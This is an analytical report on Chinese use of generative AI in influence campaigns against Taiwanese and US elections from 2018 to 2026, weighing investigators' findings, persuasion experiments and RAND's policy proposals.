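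In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed for RAND more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related publications, covering January 2024 to July 2025. The main interest was speeding up "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, followed by logistics. Long-standing complaints about scarce data persisted, along with worries about commanders who understand too little about AI and new weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

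Influence operations are a small part of these findings, partly because Wang and colleagues chose to study other uses of AI that earlier RAND work had not covered. They name cognitive domain operations as an area where the PLA may use more advanced AI in the future. They also warn that what PLA researchers publish in journals may not match what PLA units do.

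## AI in Chinese influence campaigns and elections

In 2023 Marcellino and colleagues compared the coming threat with Russia's interference in the 2016 U.S. election, which had concentrated on swing states and a few groups of voters. They wrote that generative AI offered "the potential to target the whole country with tailored content by 2024". This was about right as a forecast of what the technology would allow. By 2024 anyone with a modest budget could have a language model write posts for every kind of American voter, although getting the whole country to read them would be much harder. The Chinese campaigns that investigators caught that year were far smaller in scale.

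### Taiwan from 2018 to 2025

Beijing has used Taiwan to test this kind of work. In 2018 Taiwan's government accused the SSF of using fake accounts and fake news to interfere in that November's local elections, as practice for the 2020 presidential election, but offered no public proof. State media reportedly made videos and other material, which the SSF and pro-government commenters then spread on social media.

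By 2020, Chinese operators relied more on content farms, websites that turn out misleading articles in bulk, and tried to pay Taiwanese influencers to slip pro-Beijing messages into their usual posts. Marcellino and colleagues report that foreign researchers judged the effect on the election result "minimal at best", although the campaign seems to have worsened political polarisation somewhat. Many Taiwanese found the material easy to spot. Some of it used the mainland's simplified characters instead of the traditional ones used in Taiwan.

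Taiwan's January 2024 presidential election was its first since the release of ChatGPT. Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan steps up AI defenses as China election interference fears grow* (2026) lists AI material that the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) says circulated at the time. The list includes a suspected fake recording of Terry Gou, a businessman who had hoped to run, and videos promoting *The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen*, an e-book of allegations about the outgoing president. Synthetic voices narrated the videos, which Taiwanese officials attributed to China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, found that generative AI also helped produce spam on a large scale.

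Lai Ching-te, the DPP candidate whom Beijing regards as a separatist, won. Nobody knows how the vote would have gone without the videos, so his victory does not show that they had no effect. The videos used AI to improve the message, but the believable messengers that worried RAND were still missing. They were also missing in 2025, when Taiwan voted on recalling lawmakers friendly to China. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, describes 51 China-linked accounts that posed as Taiwanese women on dating sites and posted the same slogan 91 times. Li had complained about this sameness six years earlier.

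### Taiwan's local elections of November 2026

More convincing personas appeared before the mayoral and county elections of 28 November 2026. webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026) summarises a New York Times article on research by Vanderbilt University and Doublethink Lab. The researchers found accounts that posted about food, animals and celebrities, then gradually began to support unification. Some spent months attracting Instagram followers with provocative AI-generated images, then added politics to their posts on Threads, Meta's text-based platform. Others posed as DPP supporters while amplifying pro-China accounts.

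This is close to the advice on manipulating Facebook that two Base 311 authors gave in 2018, but the resemblance is weak evidence of a PLA role because any patient operator would do the same. The accounts were not fully automatic. Some combined AI images with human writing, and some posted during office hours, as employees would. The researchers found no evidence of messages tailored to people with particular views, a technique that GoLaxy had been exploring and RAND had forecast.

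The Vanderbilt team identified automated accounts with a tool that examines language patterns, tone and word choice, so its findings depend on judgements of style. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a more direct sign of AI use. Someone at a Chinese content farm published an article that still contained part of the AI instructions, including an order to write for Taiwanese readers in traditional characters. The line disappeared within two minutes but remained in the editing history. A language model can correct the failure to adapt text for Taiwanese readers, which had exposed earlier campaigns.

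The reach of these campaigns is disputed. AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Taiwan flagged nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta. One government report covered 2,400 of them, which fell into 27 clusters with similar names. Another covered some 260 accounts that had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, mostly attacking DPP politicians and policies. Officials counted 2.35 million interactions with the videos, or about 1,100 per video.

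Meta replied that it had removed the flagged accounts, that none had posted about the election and that most had no followers. The two groups total nearly 2,700, so Meta's answer seems to cover both. If so, it contradicts the officials, but Meta may have been describing only the larger group.

Six days after the vote, CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reported Doublethink Lab's finding that posts from just 100 suspected accounts had drawn more than 25 million views. This finding is harder to dismiss because the accounts clearly had an audience, though view counts don't show how many people saw the posts or whether the posts changed any votes.

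In October, Taiwan's National Security Bureau gave a much larger figure, counting more than 2.5 million disputed or false items from China in nine months. That was a rise of about 48 per cent, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). The figure measures output, so it could rise steeply even if no more people read the items.

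### The American elections of 2024 and 2026

The main Chinese network in the United States is Spamouflage, which has run for years and is named for its mix of political posts and spam. Before the 2024 presidential election, the research company Graphika found that some of its accounts posed as American voters, attacked both parties and cast doubt on the voting system. In October 2024, Microsoft reported that the network had also targeted several Republican members of Congress who criticised Beijing, though these posts did not always draw much engagement.

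Spamouflage behaved in much the same way before the November 2026 midterms. *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026) reports that Graphika identified a few accounts that spread divisive political content or amplified invented Trump supporters. One of them had more than 200,000 followers and posed as a blog about Philippine culture. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who has tracked the network, said there was "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation". He considered it better at harassing Chinese critics abroad than at imitating Americans. The story does not mention AI.

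People familiar with American intelligence on the midterms described Russia as more aggressive than China or Iran, according to *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026). All three countries had used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan propaganda, but it was not clear whether they were using them to target the midterms.

The record for 2026 has gaps. On 29 October, the day before Graphika published its findings, Cook (2026) wrote in *PRC Media Influence and U.S. Midterms* that public reporting had identified no visible Chinese activity aimed at the elections. Cook also pointed out that hardly anyone was studying WeChat, the messaging app that many Chinese-speaking Americans use, or the Chinese AI models on which American developers build products.

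### The data centre campaign

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) is the fullest recent account of how Chinese operators use a chatbot. The company had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, whose users wrote requests in Chinese for comments and pictures in English. The comments blamed data centres and AI for higher electricity bills. The users also asked for comic strips, based on a real regional newspaper's reporting, about rising prices in a power grid operator's auctions. Accounts that were probably fake posted the results on X, next to links to real news stories.

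The same users also targeted Chinese people living abroad. They asked the model to insult Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, but it refused to write personal attacks on him. They posed as Chinese immigrants in America, including students, mothers and clerks, to encourage a former Chinese police officer to talk about the country's failings.

Besides content, they asked the chatbot for code to automate routine work on their accounts and for help polishing reports on their own performance. One report recommended believable personas with daily lives, accounts that support one another, and repeated testing of topics and audiences. Most of Li's five stages appear in this work, but people ran the campaign and used the chatbot for separate tasks, whereas Li wanted software to carry out an order from start to finish.

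OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. The company attributed it to a social media team at a private Chinese technology firm that worked for provincial governments. A second group in the report produced cartoons and comments against American tariffs, some of them for Taiwanese readers. OpenAI put this group in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks campaigns by how far they spread. The group's users wrote like people in China's police system, but OpenAI could not establish who employed them.

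OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit if the public associated opposition to them with Beijing. But it called the debate legitimate and conceded that the campaign had apparently not shifted opinion, which makes its factual findings more credible.

### Which agencies investigators named

Taiwan's accusation of 2018 is the only one of these attributions that names the PLA.

| Campaign | Attribution | PLA named? |
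|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2018 | The SSF, according to Taiwan's government | Yes |
| Taiwan, 2020 | China in general | Only in the 2018 accusation, which called that year's campaign practice for 2020 |
| Taiwan, January 2024 | Ministry of State Security, for the videos | No |
| United States, 2024 | Spamouflage | No |
| Taiwan, 2025 recall votes | China-linked accounts | No |
| Data centre posts, 2026 | A private firm with provincial government clients | No |
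| Tariff posts, 2026 | Probably China-based users; employer unknown | No |
| United States, 2026 midterms | Spamouflage | No |
| Taiwan, November 2026 | Operators "in China or Russia", in one official report | No |

Chinese police probably run Spamouflage. In April 2023, U.S. prosecutors charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security over a fake-account operation that researchers connect to the network, and Meta later linked Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan* (Barnes, 2026) attributes the AI personas of November 2026 only to a group aligned with the Chinese government. The PLA may be behind some of the unattributed accounts, but the campaigns that investigators have traced most closely lead to the police, the civilian intelligence service and contractors.

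### What takedown reports miss

Most of this evidence comes from companies that detected a campaign, and each company sees only part of it. OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT but not what they ask models running on their own computers. Its investigators had already learned that Chinese plans for "cyber special operations" favour Chinese models that operators run locally, so the two groups in the June report were those careless enough, or free enough, to use an American service. Social media platforms can see the posts but often cannot tell what wrote them.

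Low engagement is also a biased measure of how effective these campaigns are, because crude networks are easier to catch and accounts removed early have no time to find an audience. Campaigns in takedown reports are therefore probably weaker than average. But a campaign powerful enough to move a national election would be hard to hide, because it would have to reach millions of people, some of whom would look into it.

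### What experiments add

Experiments avoid this bias because researchers decide who sees what. The largest experimental study of AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues, and compared the opinions of people a model had tried to persuade with those of a control group. On a 100-point scale, the average set-up shifted opinion by about nine points and the most persuasive by about 16. More than a third of the effect remained after a month.

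Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point on average. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to fill its answers with facts and evidence, helped far more, though the more persuasive set-ups also made more false claims. The small effect of tailoring weakens RAND's forecast about tailored content. But conversation was roughly 40 to 50 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model, which supports RAND's concern about personas that can hold a conversation.

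The participants had agreed to talk to the model, but an operator would first have to find people willing to do so. If fake personas drew one voter in a thousand into such a conversation, a nine-point shift among those voters would move the national average by less than a hundredth of a point.

The best evidence on AI in a working propaganda outlet comes from DCWeekly, a website with Russian ties that posed as an American news outlet. In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack, Linvill and two colleagues studied the site, which began using an OpenAI model in September 2023. Its output then more than doubled, and it covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed articles from before and after the change to 880 American adults and found that the AI-assisted ones were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study did not test whether the site gained more readers.

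### The dispute over impact

RAND's warning is based on convincing personas becoming cheaper to create. Graphika's *Deepfakes, Noise and Doubt* describes a small example, in which Spamouflage accounts spread a poster, probably AI-generated, with text disparaging several candidates in the Tibetan exile community's elections. An operator would once have needed an illustrator and a fluent translator to make such a poster for so small an audience.

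Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue the opposing case in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They say false content was already cheap to produce and plentiful, and that most people see little of it because they do not look for it. In their view, additional false content mainly competes for the attention of the minority who do. Gregory Eady and colleagues' 2023 study of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign supports this argument. The campaign was part of the interference that RAND used as its benchmark. One per cent of the users in the study's sample accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

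Most of the American evidence since then supports Simon and his colleagues. The evidence from Taiwan fits their argument less well, because the 2026 accounts used AI images to attract followers before posting about politics. Generative AI can therefore help distribute posts as well as write them, at least on a platform that recommends posts from strangers.

Neither side has much evidence on astroturfing, which works by changing what people believe their neighbours think. An experiment with a single chatbot does not test that. A test would need a whole network of AI personas, and full-scale swarms were still theoretical in January 2026, according to UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026). Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist quoted there, expects people to trust unknown voices online less, which would help celebrities and hurt genuine grassroots movements. Chew (2026),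 in *Tackling doubt and distrust*, likewise reports experts' view that disinformation can erode trust in democracy without directly changing votes. Suspicion was already part of the 2026 campaign in Taipei, where one politician hinted that people defending the DPP's candidate online were paid propagandists.

Marcellino and colleagues cited research in which campaigns failed to change strongly held opinions, and concluded that "we do not have clarity on how serious the threat is". They expected real effects mainly because America's adversaries evidently believe such campaigns work. This is weak support, because a contractor gets paid for posts and reports whether or not anyone changes their mind, and the officials who hire it may have no better measure of success.

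### RAND's proposals and their fate

Marcellino and colleagues presented their proposals as options with drawbacks. Because tools for detecting AI text were easy to fool, they wanted platforms to focus on fake accounts, making them harder to open and removing them faster. This costs platforms money and slows their growth somewhat. Platforms still remove fake accounts, as Meta's removals in Taiwan show, but almost all the accounts that Taiwan flagged were less than four months old, so operators can evidently replace the ones they lose.

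A stricter option was to make platforms verify who is behind each account, much as banks verify their customers. This would make it harder to run large numbers of fake accounts, but it would also take anonymity away from people who criticise governments or hold unpopular views. The United States has not adopted such a requirement. X took a milder step in November 2025, when it began showing the country in which an account is based. Similar information helped Taiwanese officials, who found that 74 per cent of the 2,400 accounts listed China as their location. Location information would not have exposed the network that Meta removed earlier in 2026, which, Jao writes, had posed as Taiwanese.

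RAND also favoured rules that would give outside researchers access to platform data. Access has mostly shrunk in the United States. X ended free access for researchers in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many of them used to track how posts spread.

The proposal on attribution was to agree on standards and have governments help name those responsible. Naming the wrong culprit would be damaging, and a public accusation can draw attention to a campaign that was failing to attract it. The US government has since cut much of its capacity for this work. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the federal cybersecurity agency put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave. The State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation in April, and in August the Director of National Intelligence announced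 that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Officials argued that such work had led to the censorship of Americans. Companies, universities and Taiwanese groups produced most of the public findings of 2026, and few of them can intercept communications or compel anyone to hand over records.

Taiwan kept its defences but has trouble using some of them. Under a 2023 law, a candidate can ask the police to examine a suspected deepfake, and platforms must remove a confirmed one within two days. Lin (2026), in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*, found that nobody had reported an election deepfake through this procedure in three years, and blamed the safeguards that legislators added to protect free speech.

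The last proposal was to talk to China, at first through unofficial meetings of experts and perhaps eventually about arms control, though Marcellino and colleagues expected mutual distrust to limit the results. The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. They announced no agreement on influence operations. Such an agreement would be hard to negotiate while China denies conducting influence operations against American elections, as its embassy in Washington did again in October 2026.
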